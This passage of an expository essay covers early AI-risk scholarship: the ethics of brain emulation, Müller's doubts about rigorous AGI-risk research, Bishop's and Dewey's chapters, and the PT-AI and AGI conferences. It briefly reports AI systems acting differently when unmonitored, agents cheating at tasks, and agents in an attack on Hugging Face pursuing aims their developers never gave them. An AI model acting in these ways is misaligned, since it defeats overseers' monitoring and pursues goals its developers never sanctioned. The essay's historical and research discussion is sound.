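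Sandberg hoped that emulations would eventually replace many animal experiments. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk he gave in Oxford, describes a perfect copy as "the ideal lab animal". But an experiment too painful for a real mouse might be too painful for the copy as well. Researchers would also have to use living animals to develop the technology, with no guarantee of success.

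Replacing real animals with emulations could still greatly reduce suffering, but this depends on the number of runs. If each emulated rat has a 10% chance of being able to suffer, replacing 100 real rats with 100 emulated runs reduces the expected number of suffering rats from 100 to 10. But if the laboratory does 5,000 runs because copies cost little, the expected number rises to 500, five times as many as with real rats. Reducing suffering therefore requires limiting the number of runs as well as the pain in each.

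### Emulated people

Human emulations raise the same questions and several new ones, beginning with consent. Unlike an emulated rat, an emulation of an adult volunteer would remember agreeing to the scan. But the volunteer agreed without knowing what existence as software would be like. Chomanski also points out that nobody can ask an emulation for its consent before it exists. And permission to make one copy may not cover making a hundred.

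An early human emulation might be damaged or distressed. Sandberg's rule forbids deleting it if the law forbids ending the life of a biological person in the same condition. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his warning that this could leave many emulated "patients" using up resources with no realistic chance of a cure. Operators could pause them until somebody found a way to repair them, but the pause might last forever.

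Stopping an emulation is not quite the same as killing it, however. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is bad for several connected reasons: it may involve suffering, and it always ends experience and identity irreversibly. With emulations, these harms can occur separately. An emulation destroyed at three o'clock and restored from a backup made at noon loses three hours of memories, which he called a partial death. Similarly, deleting one of two copies a second after they separate destroys almost nothing that the other doesn't have, but deleting it after they have lived apart for ten years destroys ten years of somebody's life.

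An emulation's speed matters too. Ars Technica reports that emulations could run a million times faster than a biological brain. At that speed, an emulation left waiting for one hour would experience about 114 years. One running much slower than a biological brain couldn't take part in a conversation. In a talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether human emulations would have a right to run in real time so that they could deal with the rest of society.

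Courts or legislators would have to decide whether an emulation is a person or the property of whoever holds the scan. Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014), the publisher's press release for the paper, also discusses the legal status of copies running in parallel. If each copy inherited the original's rights, someone could make 1,000 copies before an election and gain 1,000 votes. If only one inherited them, the others would remember owning a house and being married but have no claim to either.

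Emulations would be unusually vulnerable even with full legal rights. Sandberg noted that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter them, and that they might depend on hardware they did not control. Somebody could also copy them without leaving a trace. Chomanski compares them to very small children, except that their dependence could last for their whole existence. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something that only the other can supply and can freely withhold.

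Under this definition, an emulation that could move between ten independent hosting companies would be less vulnerable than one that depended on a single laboratory. Chomanski concludes that competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority, because officials, like scientists, can't be relied on to put justice first. That seems right about the power to withhold computing time, but it is less convincing about illegal copying, because every extra company that receives an emulation's data is another place where someone could steal it.

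### How close is emulation?

By 2026 nobody had emulated a mammal's brain, but researchers had mapped a fruit fly's complete nervous system and built simulations from such maps.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model with a body. It found substantial progress on all three since Sandberg and Bostrom drew up a roadmap in 2008. Recording remains a serious obstacle, because no method could capture every individual signal from more than 90% of the neurons at once in any organism. The original map of the worm *C. elegans* cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain, with roughly 70 million neurons, would cost over a trillion dollars. Faster microscopes and AI that traces the cells in the images have since made mapping much cheaper.

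The largest of the new fly maps covers the brain and nerve cord of a male and contains about 166,700 neurons. Google Research, one of the partners, announced it in *A connectomics milestone*. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, the project took ten years and required 44 person-years of checking by hand, and the journal *Cell* published the result on 3 September 2026. Two days later a graduate student, helped by GPT-6 Astra, had a simulation based on the map flying in the game *Minecraft*.

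By March 2026, the company Eon Systems had connected a simulation of 139,255 fly neurons to a virtual body that walked and groomed itself (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). Each simulated neuron is very simple. It adds up incoming signals while the total steadily leaks away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. For example, with invented numbers, if the total keeps 90% of its value at each step and the threshold is 1, an input of 0.3 per step gives totals of 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, so the neuron fires on the fourth step. An input of 0.05 per step never takes the total above 0.5, so the neuron never fires. The connections don't change with experience, so the simulated fly can't form memories. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that a real emulation would also need some cells other than neurons and the chemical systems that adjust how neurons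 behave.

Lifelike movement is poor evidence that such a model resembles the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. This supports Sandberg's choice of internal activity over behaviour as the test of a good copy. It also reveals a gap in his rule, which requires an original for comparison, because the worm-fly combination has two originals and faithfully copies neither.

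### Has anyone adopted the rule?

Public unease came before regulation. When people had the virtual fly play video games and trade cryptocurrency, one Reddit user suggested that they were torturing it. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault answered firmly that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. That is a good reason to deny that they were emulations, which puts them outside Sandberg's rule, but it doesn't show that a better simulation would feel nothing.

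Philosophers have discussed Sandberg's question more than his answer. Thomas Metzinger wanted to ban research on artificial consciousness because it might create enormous suffering that nobody could detect. John Basl preferred milder precautions. Bostrom, in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, looked for ways to do research that respect the moral status of digital subjects. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a response to Eon's fly, argues that emulation will make digital suffering measurable. Researchers could check whether an emulated mouse has the brain activity that accompanies distress in real mice, but someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue would not accept this as a measurement of suffering.

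There is little sign that any regulator or ethics committee has adopted the rule. It would have changed almost nothing so far, because treating an emulated fly like a real one still lets an experimenter do nearly anything to it. The first serious test would be an emulated mouse, which Eon has named as its next target. A mouse brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the nervous system in the male fly map.

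## Was rigorous work on the risks of AGI possible yet?

Sandberg could at least compare an emulation with the brain it copied. Researchers studying the risks of AGI in general had no such machine to examine, and Müller, who edited their papers, doubted in print that they could do rigorous work. He set out his reasons in a note on method at the end of *Risks of general artificial intelligence*:

1. Nobody knows what form general AI will take, when it might reach human level, or how fast it would go beyond that. Researchers are trying to control something before they know what it is.
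2. The proposed remedies assume a form anyway. Making a machine friendly, confining it, or trusting it to be good all treat it as an agent with goals, "rather like us".
3. A superintelligence might have no goals, perhaps because it lacks desires, consciousness or a body. Dreyfus, Searle and more recent cognitive scientists had given reasons to think that AI is unlikely to produce full agents.
4. A superintelligence that is not an agent could still be dangerous, but researchers know even less about it.
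5. Calling it "intelligent" adds little, because intelligence has no single scale.
6. If it is far more intelligent than people, they might be unable to understand or control it however much they learn.

Müller concluded that the work was in danger of looking like "theological speculation".

Invented scores can illustrate his fifth point. Suppose machine A scores 90 for mathematics and 40 for dealing with people, while machine B scores 60 for both. On a plain average, A is ahead by 65 to 60. If dealing with people counts double, B is ahead by 60 to about 57, so neither machine is simply the more intelligent one. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence still works, since a machine that is better at almost everything comes out ahead on almost any weighting. The point is a bigger problem for the argument that AI is climbing a scale and will soon pass the human mark, because there may be no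 such scale.

Müller's point about goals is weaker than it looks. He asked whether anything can have real goals, as opposed to a technical utility function, without being able to feel pleasure and pain. The answer matters for how people should treat a machine, but Omohundro's chess robot needs only the utility function to be dangerous. The sixth point also goes too far, as Müller partly acknowledged by writing that it needed clarification. A weak chess player can predict who will win a game against a champion without being able to predict the champion's moves.

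Much of the special issue is rigorous about what would follow if its assumptions held. Potapov and Rodionov use equations to specify exactly what a certain kind of agent would do. Müller doubts whether any future machine will be that kind of agent, and more careful equations cannot settle that question.

### The 3% plane

Müller published the papers anyway because he thought that "cautious progress is better than nothing" and that the stakes were so high. He wrote that if a plane had a 3% chance of crashing, that would be reason enough to get off, so a 3% chance of human extinction is reason enough to do the research. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, likewise thought an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were moderately small.

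The comparison leaves out whether the research would work. A passenger who gets off escapes the whole risk at the cost of a missed flight. Research removes only part of a risk, and perhaps none of it:

expected benefit = chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the research removes × what is at stake

Suppose the chance is 3% and the research removes a hundredth of it. With eight billion lives at stake, that saves 2.4 million lives on average. Removing only a ten-thousandth would still save 24,000, so the research can be worth doing even if it reduces the risk very little. But if Müller's doubts are entirely right, the research doesn't reduce the risk at all. It could even do harm if a mistaken theory of safety made builders overconfident.

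Taken literally, the comparison also supports stopping the building of AGI rather than studying its risks, since a passenger who learned of a 3% risk would get off the plane. Müller didn't propose that. The 3% was also only an example, whereas an airline could estimate its risk from past flights. The participants in his own poll gave an existential catastrophe a much higher probability, but that was opinion too.

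### Why the authors avoided "singularity"

None of the authors in the issue used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and only one of the 39 submissions had it in the title or subtitle. The authors preferred "intelligence explosion", "superintelligence", "acceleration" or "AGI". *Risks of general artificial intelligence* attributes this to the word's association with transhumanism, techno-optimism and Kurzweil, who in Müller's view ignored the difficulties and risks of AI, for example by equating intelligence with computing power. He thought conviction and fervour drove debates about the singularity, which encouraged amateurism and vitriol. He made one notable exception, for a 2010 article by David Chalmers and the discussion that followed it.

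Bostrom dropped the word for similar reasons, complaining that people used it in many different senses and that it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations". He also wanted to separate his case from curves of economic growth, which many writers on the singularity had extended into the future. This made the discussion more precise, because someone can now accept that superintelligence is possible and reject the curves. Two years earlier, Müller had called the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence "now acceptable", so the subject seems to have gained standing despite the declining reputation of its old name. Müller still saw a danger despite the better vocabulary, and when he revised the editorial for the 2016 book *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, he warned of "ideological fervour" as well as theology.

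### Bishop's case against superintelligence

The only paper in that book to use the word "singularity" was one of its two new chapters, by Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London. He was answering Stephen Hawking, who had said on television in December 2014 that AI could redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop argued that machines could threaten human existence, but not by becoming more intelligent than people. He thought computers would always lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight.

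Bishop's argument about consciousness, which he called "Dancing with Pixies", is meant to show that the opposing view leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose a robot is conscious because its computer runs a certain program. On one run, the computer goes through the states A, B, A, C. Meanwhile, a cup of tea cools from 80 degrees to 79, 78 and 77. Someone can label 80 and 78 as "A", 79 as "B" and 77 as "C", and the tea has then gone through the same sequence. If the sequence is enough for consciousness, the tea is conscious too, and so is practically everything else. He thought most people would reject that conclusion and should therefore reject machine consciousness.

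Critics, including Chalmers, reply that the tea would have cooled the same way whatever happened to the robot, whereas the computer would have gone through different states if its input had been different. Bishop's argument considers only one run on one input. It therefore works only if what a system would have done on other inputs makes no difference to what it feels, and philosophers disagree about that.

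Bishop based his argument about understanding on Searle's Chinese room, which he applied to a Google network that had learned to pick out cats from ten million images taken from YouTube videos. He also cited evidence that researchers could make such networks mislabel a picture by changing it in ways people can't see, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. This suggests that the networks were not recognising cats as people do. For his argument about insight, he used Roger Penrose's version of Lucas's earlier argument from Gödel's theorem, and admitted that critics had attacked it at length.

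Bishop inferred a permanent "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI would always be more capable than the AI alone. He also thought a machine without consciousness or understanding couldn't form goals of its own. Any apparent goal would come from its designer, and a robot would have no basis for trying to subjugate people unless an engineer had programmed it to.

### Artificial stupidity

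Bishop feared the military use of ordinary AI. He belonged to a committee of experts campaigning on robotic weapons, and he doubted that such weapons could reliably tell combatants from civilians, use proportionate force, or determine when force was necessary, as the laws of war require. He quoted an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

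Bishop also worried about machines reacting to each other. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a textbook about flies up to $23,698,655.93. Programs need very little intelligence to do this. If one always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 30% more, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, and a $50 book costs nearly $25 million after 52 rounds. Bishop imagined a similar escalation between armed robots on the border between North and South Korea, where South Korea had installed gun-carrying robots in 2010, though people still operated those remotely.

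The example of the fly book is a problem for the rest of Bishop's case. Neither pricing program was conscious or understood books, and presumably nobody intended the $23 million price. If simple programs can produce a result that no designer wanted, a far more capable one might do so as well. Even if his arguments about consciousness and understanding are sound, they don't show that superintelligent behaviour would be safe. To show that, he also needs to claim that machines can't match what people *do*, and only his argument about insight directly supports that claim.

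Searle made much the same inference in his review of Bostrom's book in October 2014. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as dismissing the danger because such computers have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) finds his criticism persuasive and quotes his assurance that nobody need fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". But that assurance depends mostly on the word "intentionally", and computers could destroy people without intending to.

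### Dewey's race against the odds

The other new chapter, by Daniel Dewey of FHI, starts from a premise that Bishop rejected. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) supposed that each AI project might at some point carry a risk of *fast takeoff*, a rapid rise to superintelligence that leaves people little time to react. Humanity's chance of survival would then shrink exponentially as the number of projects grew. The table uses invented risks and assumes that the projects are independent.

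| Number of projects | Survival if each has a 5% risk | Survival if each has a 2.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 78% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% |

Halving the risk only doubles the number of projects it takes to reach the same low odds. Dewey therefore looked for ways to end the period of risk altogether, and found four kinds of strategy that might plausibly do it:

- international coordination, in which governments agree to control dangerous projects
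- a "sovereign AI", a powerful system that acts on its own authority and prevents other projects from causing a catastrophe
- an "AI-empowered project", whose human members use AI to gain enough power to do the same
- some other decisive technological advantage

He thought any strategy would have to work even if governments nationalised, regulated or restricted projects. It would also have to succeed even though controlling an AI takes more work than building one, and many projects would be unable or unwilling to do the extra work. The second and third strategies are uncomfortable because they use the dangerous technology to contain itself. A sovereign AI with a mistaken goal could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

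Although Dewey took fast takeoff seriously, he shared some of Müller's doubts about method. In slides from May 2014, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, he judged that planning a complete solution was "probably too hard" for lack of information. He preferred to work on smaller questions, such as how instrumental goals arise and whether designers can keep a system's side effects from becoming global, so that people facing the danger later would at least be better informed. He took climate science as his example, where part-time academic work had been critical early on and simple models had remained useful. This is a better answer to Müller than the plane, because it explains how research might help before anyone knows what the machine will look like.

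### "Normal ethics" and "existential risks"

Müller saw the two chapters as signs of a widening split between a "normal ethics" side, which stressed the obstacles AI still faced, and an "existential risks" side, which stressed the danger to humanity. The labels fit Bishop poorly, since he considered autonomous weapons an existential threat. Bishop and Dewey disagreed less about the size of the danger than about whether it would come from very capable machines or incompetent ones.

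Müller had noticed a related division in Thessaloniki, between participants who cared about mental properties and those who cared only about behaviour. By 2016 he thought people who looked only at behaviour had gone too far. He complained that the existential risk tradition "literally dispensed with" consciousness and mental content in a footnote of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that it ignored embodiment and the rest of cognitive science.

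The charge about consciousness is a little unfair. Bostrom raised the subject in his main text, where he said that whether a superintelligence has experiences might matter greatly for moral questions, but that his book was about causes and consequences. That is a reasonable limit for a book about what such a machine would do. Müller's complaint about embodiment is stronger. If intelligence depends on having a body, that affects what engineers can build and how soon, so it belongs among the causes Bostrom wanted to study.

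Müller thought each side had something to learn from the other. In his view, Dreyfus was right about first-step fallacies, and Bostrom was right that past failures don't show AI to be impossible. Since either side could be wrong about whether superintelligence will arrive, he wanted researchers to study its consequences and to take into account the critics' arguments about its limits.

### Does the danger depend on consciousness?

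Most later work on risk has followed Bostrom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the question of consciousness unnecessary for safety, because an unconscious system could still notice when people are monitoring it and behave differently when unmonitored. Researchers can test for that ability without knowing whether the system feels anything.

Bostrom had earlier defined a superintelligence as one that outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and said this left open whether it is conscious. Vinding, in *Consciousness*, denied that it does. His objection has some force if one of those fields is exploring what experiences are like, which an unconscious machine might be unable to do. But such a machine could still be far ahead of humans in strategy, engineering and persuasion, which matter more to how dangerous it would be.

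Some people who worry about AI see Müller's uncertainty as a reason for alarm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found four speakers who reasoned that a superintelligence need not be conscious, embodied or anything like a human mind, so people might be unable to imagine its goals and methods, and might fail to see the danger coming. Müller started from nearly the same premise but concluded that researchers should be careful about claiming to know anything. Ignorance is a reason to be careful about both the danger and claims to knowledge, but it doesn't show that the danger is probable.

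The two sides still misread each other. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes to AGI advocates the view that artificial consciousness is so clearly coming that people must deal with existential risk now. Some advocates may believe that, but Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments don't depend on it.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) gives a reason to consider consciousness after all. An AI that believed it was conscious might regard itself as a "utility monster", a being whose welfare counts for so much that everyone else should be sacrificed to it. It could then kill people out of moral conviction. The paper proposes building AI that is provably unconscious and knows it. But this danger comes from what the machine believes, and an unconscious machine could hold the same belief by mistake. Proving that a machine is unconscious would also require an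 agreed theory of consciousness, and none exists. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) still describes machine consciousness as deeply contested.

### The doubts in 2026

The organisers of AGI-Impacts called their field "non-experimental". Researchers can now experiment by giving thousands of AI agents the same task, changing one condition and counting how many cheat, as Vaid did. Rigorous work on the risks of existing systems is therefore possible, but it is less clear how much this work applies to a superintelligence, which engineers might build quite differently.

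The attack on Hugging Face weakens the doubt about agency, because the agents pursued aims that their developers hadn't given them, whether or not they felt anything. It also counts against Bishop's claim that a machine would turn on people only if an engineer had programmed it to. He was right that a machine's goals come from its makers, but those goals can come from what the makers rewarded by accident.

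Bishop's argument from mathematical insight has held up worst. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so some of the hardest problems in mathematics can be solved without whatever mathematicians have that computers lack. His prediction that a person and an AI together will always do better than the AI alone is still open. Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard on any task. The contrast between this failure and the success in mathematics also supports Müller's point that intelligence has no single scale.

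The argument from embodiment is also weaker now. *Measuring the Machine* quotes Browning and LeCun as saying that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. The most capable systems of 2026 also learned from images and from practice at tasks, so they don't refute that claim directly. But they reached their abilities without a humanlike body, which Bishop and Dreyfus would not have expected. None of this affects Searle's argument about understanding, which was always compatible with a machine that gives perfect answers.

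Nobody has settled how fast AI would move beyond human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months, which is close to Dewey's premise. In 2014 Dewey warned that building the necessary knowledge, as climate scientists did, might take "tens to hundreds of years". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away.

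## Did philosophers and AGI researchers get a shared venue?

A month before AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts, the University of Oxford's *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence* said the joint meeting would bring leading AGI researchers and philosophers "into dialogue". In the same notice, Bostrom said safety, ethics and social effects were essential ingredients of AGI research and "cannot be sprinkled on later". The two groups shared an audience for two afternoons in December 2012, but they never got a regular joint meeting, and their separate conference series are both still running.

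### Who spoke to both groups

The conference programmes give a rough measure of how much dialogue took place, because they show who spoke to more than one of the audiences. They don't record people who only listened or talked informally. The table covers the four meetings from 2011 to 2013. It combines the programmes with what is known about the 13 talks at AGI-Impacts, of which 12 have been identified.

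| Person | PT-AI 2011 | AGI-12 | AGI-Impacts | PT-AI 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Talk | Keynote | Organiser | Co-author of a talk |
| Müller | Organiser | Local organiser | Organiser | Organiser, talk |
| Sandberg | Talk | Local organiser | Talk | Chair of a session |
| Armstrong | Talk | Local organiser | Talk | – |
| Yampolskiy | Two talks | – | Talk | – |
| Brundage | – | – | Talk | Talk |
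| Sloman | Talk | Tutorial | – | Talk |
| Tarek Besold | Talk | Co-author of a paper | – | Talk |
| Bach | Two talks | Paper, discussion | – | – |
| Ben Goertzel | – | Chair, papers | Talk | – |
| Potapov and Rodionov | – | Papers | Talk | – |

Only Bostrom, Müller and Sandberg took part in all four venues, and all three worked at Oxford. The remaining overlap is small and divides by subject.

Sloman, Besold and Bach moved between the philosophers and the AGI researchers, but none of their talks was about risk. In Thessaloniki, Bach argued against enactivism, the view that a mind arises from a body's activity in its surroundings. In 2013 Besold discussed which kinds of thinking a computer can finish in a reasonable time, and Sloman asked why it is so hard to make human-like AI mathematicians. Philosophers and AGI researchers evidently needed no special arrangement to discuss how minds work.

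There was much less movement between the conferences on the subject of risk. Armstrong, Sandberg and Yampolskiy are the only Thessaloniki speakers known to have given talks at AGI-Impacts, and they had already spoken about superintelligence, AI safety or brain emulation in 2011. None of the philosophers who discussed embodiment, meaning or consciousness in Thessaloniki is known to have spoken at AGI-Impacts. In the other direction, Goertzel, Potapov and Rodionov didn't speak at either PT-AI conference. Brundage was the only speaker from outside Oxford to go from AGI-Impacts to PT-AI 2013.

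### PT-AI 2013 in Oxford

The second PT-AI conference took place at St Antony's College on 21 and 22 September 2013. PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists eight keynotes and 34 shorter talks, plus posters. Müller put the rejection rate for the shorter talks at 66%, which implies about 100 submissions. Fifteen of the 42 talks had an author who had also spoken in Thessaloniki, so the series was beginning to have regular speakers.

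Stuart Russell opened the conference with "Rationality and Intelligence". The philosopher Daniel Dennett closed it by asking what kind of computers brains are, if they are computers at all. The other keynote speakers were:

- Jean-Christophe Baillie of the company Aldebaran Robotics, on developmental robotics, which tries to get robots to learn in stages as children do
- Selmer Bringsjord, on Watson, IBM's question-answering system
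- Theodore Berger, on an implant meant to restore memory
- Murray Shanahan, on consciousness and the frame problem
- Michael Wheeler, on extended cognition, the idea that thinking can take place partly outside the head, for example in a notebook
- Luciano Floridi, on how the world is becoming easier for AI to operate in

None of these titles mentions superintelligence or danger, although the PT-AI organisers had now listed "super-intelligence" and the "social impact of present and future AI" among the themes. The 2011 call had included neither.

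Judging by their titles, only three of the 42 talks (7%) were about the future of AI or how to manage it. Müller presented the expert poll he had run with Bostrom, and Brundage spoke on responsible innovation. Robin Zebrowski's "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)" used theories of the extended mind to argue against AI. Matthias Scheutz's talk on why autonomous machines need moral competence could arguably be counted as a fourth. The share in 2011 had been just under 8%, so a year of contact with the AGI community had not made the philosophers' conference more concerned with superintelligence. None of the titles suggests a talk on how to control a superintelligence. Brundage and Zebrowski spoke at the same time in different rooms.

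The reviewers may have rejected papers on risk, or hardly anyone may have submitted any. A rejection rate of two thirds is consistent with either explanation.

Russell later became one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. About seven months after the Oxford conference, he published a warning in *The Independent* with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Müller cited it in the 2016 book as a sign that the worry was spreading. There is no evidence that the conference influenced Russell.

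The 570-page conference volume, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, was due in early 2014 but appeared in 2016. The full report on the poll was one of its chapters, so it was delayed too. PT-AI reports 41,000 downloads in the book's first year, nearly twice as many as the special issue's nine papers had in about 14 months. The two publishers may count downloads differently, but the philosophers' series clearly had many readers.

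### Who read the special issue?

The journal published view counts for each paper, and Müller archived a copy with his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. The figures run to 9 June 2015, roughly 13 to 14 months after the papers went online. "Views" combines downloads with visits to the full text on the publisher's site. The Altmetric score measures attention in sources such as news reports and social media.

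| Paper | Views | Share of views | Citations (CrossRef) | Altmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, the chess robot and safe AI | 17,559 | 82.2% | 2 | 148 |
| Sandberg, ethics of brain emulations | 2,020 | 9.5% | 1 | 77 |
| Armstrong and colleagues, AI predictions | 702 | 3.3% | 1 | 4 |
| Brundage, limits of machine ethics | 526 | 2.5% | 1 | 7 |
| Ted Goertzel, path to general AI | 194 | 0.9% | 1 | 5 |
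| Yampolskiy, utility function security | 144 | 0.7% | 1 | – |
| Potapov and Rodionov, universal empathy | 97 | 0.5% | 1 | – |
| Kornai, bounding the impact of AGI | 62 | 0.3% | 2 | – |
| Ben Goertzel, GOLEM | 52 | 0.2% | 1 | – |

The nine papers had 21,356 views, and Omohundro's accounted for about 82% of them. The median paper had 194 views. Müller's five-page editorial had 1,075 views, more than each of seven of the nine papers it introduced.

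The two papers by AGI researchers, GOLEM and the one on universal empathy, had 149 views between them on the journal's site, or 0.7% of the total. In them, people trying to build AGI explained how they would make it safe, so they were the best evidence in print of a dialogue between philosophers and AGI researchers. Some people will have read free copies elsewhere, but that applies to Omohundro's paper too, since he had posted a preprint.

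Publicity probably explains much of the gap. The two most viewed papers also have by far the highest Altmetric scores, and the publisher issued a press release for Sandberg's. A robot that robs banks to play more chess is also easier to report on than a proposal to change the form of AIXI's world models. But the figures don't rule out that the papers got publicity because they were already widely read.

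Most of the citations probably came from Müller's editorial, which refers to all nine papers, since seven of them had exactly one citation each. If so, the issue had been cited only twice elsewhere in a year, once for Omohundro's paper and once for Kornai's, which had fewer views than any other except GOLEM. Low counts were normal for the journal, though. Its impact factor was 0.527, meaning that its articles from the previous two years drew about half a citation each in 2013. At that rate, nine typical articles would collect about five citations a year, and new papers usually take longer than a year to collect that many.

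Müller reported about 20,000 downloads in the first year and said that three of the journal's five most downloaded papers came from the issue. This readership led the publishers to suggest turning the issue into a book, which became *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The case for the book therefore rested largely on one paper, written by a keynote speaker. Müller called the book the first edited volume on the risks of AI. That is roughly right, although *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection he cited, has a chapter by Yudkowsky on friendly AI.

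### The meeting that did not happen again

Early in 2013, FHI announced in *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* that it would not hold a conference the following winter because its staff were busy starting new projects. It expected to keep holding one every two years, as it had in January 2011 and December 2012, though this was not "set in stone".

The next conference would have fallen in the winter of 2014–15. There is no sign that it took place, or that anyone ever organised a second AGI-Impacts. Over the weekend of 2 January 2015, much of the Oxford Martin programme's research staff were instead in Puerto Rico for "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference organised by the new Future of Life Institute.

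The guest list was broader than Oxford's. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the guests included AI researchers from universities and companies, safety researchers, lawyers and economists, and discussed both short-term and long-term questions. Michael Osborne presented his work with Carl Frey on how automation might affect employment. The organisers of AGI-Impacts had invited papers on this kind of impact but printed none.

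In *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom showed the audience the results of the expert poll, with participants from the earlier PT-AI and AGI conferences on separate lines. A set of attendees' biographies from the Future of Life Institute, which seems to be from this meeting, includes Bostrom and Margaret Boden, who had given a keynote at AGI-12.

Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. In the 2016 book, Müller cites a paper on those priorities by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey. The book also includes Dewey's chapter on fast takeoff. Müller also noted a short statement by the current and past presidents of the main American AI association. They considered doomsday scenarios closer to science fiction than science, but urged their colleagues to help identify and study the risks. Nobody of comparable standing in mainstream AI had responded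 in this way to AGI-Impacts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the warnings by Hawking and Russell had come out in the meantime, so the Puerto Rico meeting alone can't explain the change.

The Future of Life Institute followed it with a conference at Asilomar, California, in 2017 and another, "Beneficial AGI", in 2019. Researchers on risk also began to present at ordinary AI conferences. Dewey spoke in Paris in May 2014 at a workshop on the future of AI, held during a large conference on autonomous agents. Armstrong and three MIRI researchers wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper about machines that let people correct them or shut them down, for a workshop at the American association's annual conference.

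### The AGI conferences after 2012

Risk researchers stayed involved in the AGI community for a while. A paper by Fallenstein and Soares of MIRI on agents that must trust their own successors appeared in the AGI-14 proceedings, according to the bibliography site researchr. MIRI announced two more papers for the following year's conference in *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* (2015).

One of those papers was about counterpossibles, which are questions about what would follow from something logically impossible. They matter for a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. A deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, but to compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if it gave a different one, which is logically impossible. The paper describes two attempts to make sense of such questions. AGI theorists could recognise this risk research as their own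 kind of problem, and it probably fitted their conference better than warnings did.

Another link was a workshop on the socioeconomic implications of AGI at AGI-15 in Berlin, listed in the AGI Conference's *The Eighth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. Tom Everitt, who had worked with Hutter on how to stop machines tampering with their rewards, also edited the conference's 2017 proceedings with Goertzel and Potapov, according to dblp.

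The nearest thing to a successor to the Oxford meeting was the Human-Level AI Conference, held in Prague in August 2018. Besold, one of the few people to have moved between the two groups, created it by combining the AGI conference with two others, on brain-inspired cognitive architectures and on joining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. *HLAI Conference*, by the local host, GoodAI, puts attendance at over 500, more than three times Müller's estimate for AGI-12. GoodAI organised an extra track on the future of AI, and a panel on the "AI race" and its effects on society. Its chief executive, Marek Rosa (2018), wrote in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* that the track was aimed at a wider audience and that safety was among the subjects people discussed.

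As in Oxford, though, safety work mostly appeared alongside the AGI programme rather than in it. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2018) lists 19 contributed talks, none with a title plainly about safety. Three of the ten posters were on safe superintelligence, ethics or empathy. Potapov and Rodionov presented work on computer vision, and Goertzel co-wrote a talk on learning language. One session was partly on philosophy and included a talk that applied Kant's aesthetics to "contemplative AGI agents".

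The AGI conference series has continued every year. AGI Society's *Events* advertised the nineteenth conference for San Francisco in July 2026, with Goertzel and Bach among the speakers, as in 2012. The AGI Conference now claims more than 500 participants a year, including online viewers.

### The philosophers get their association

The philosophers eventually got a more permanent organization. In 2011, *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI 2011)*, an announcement on the site of the Amsterdam logic institute ILLC, said that the Thessaloniki conference would lay the foundations for an international association called PT-AI. The Society for the Philosophy of AI followed 12 years later, in December 2023, when the fifth conference in the series met in Erlangen, Germany.

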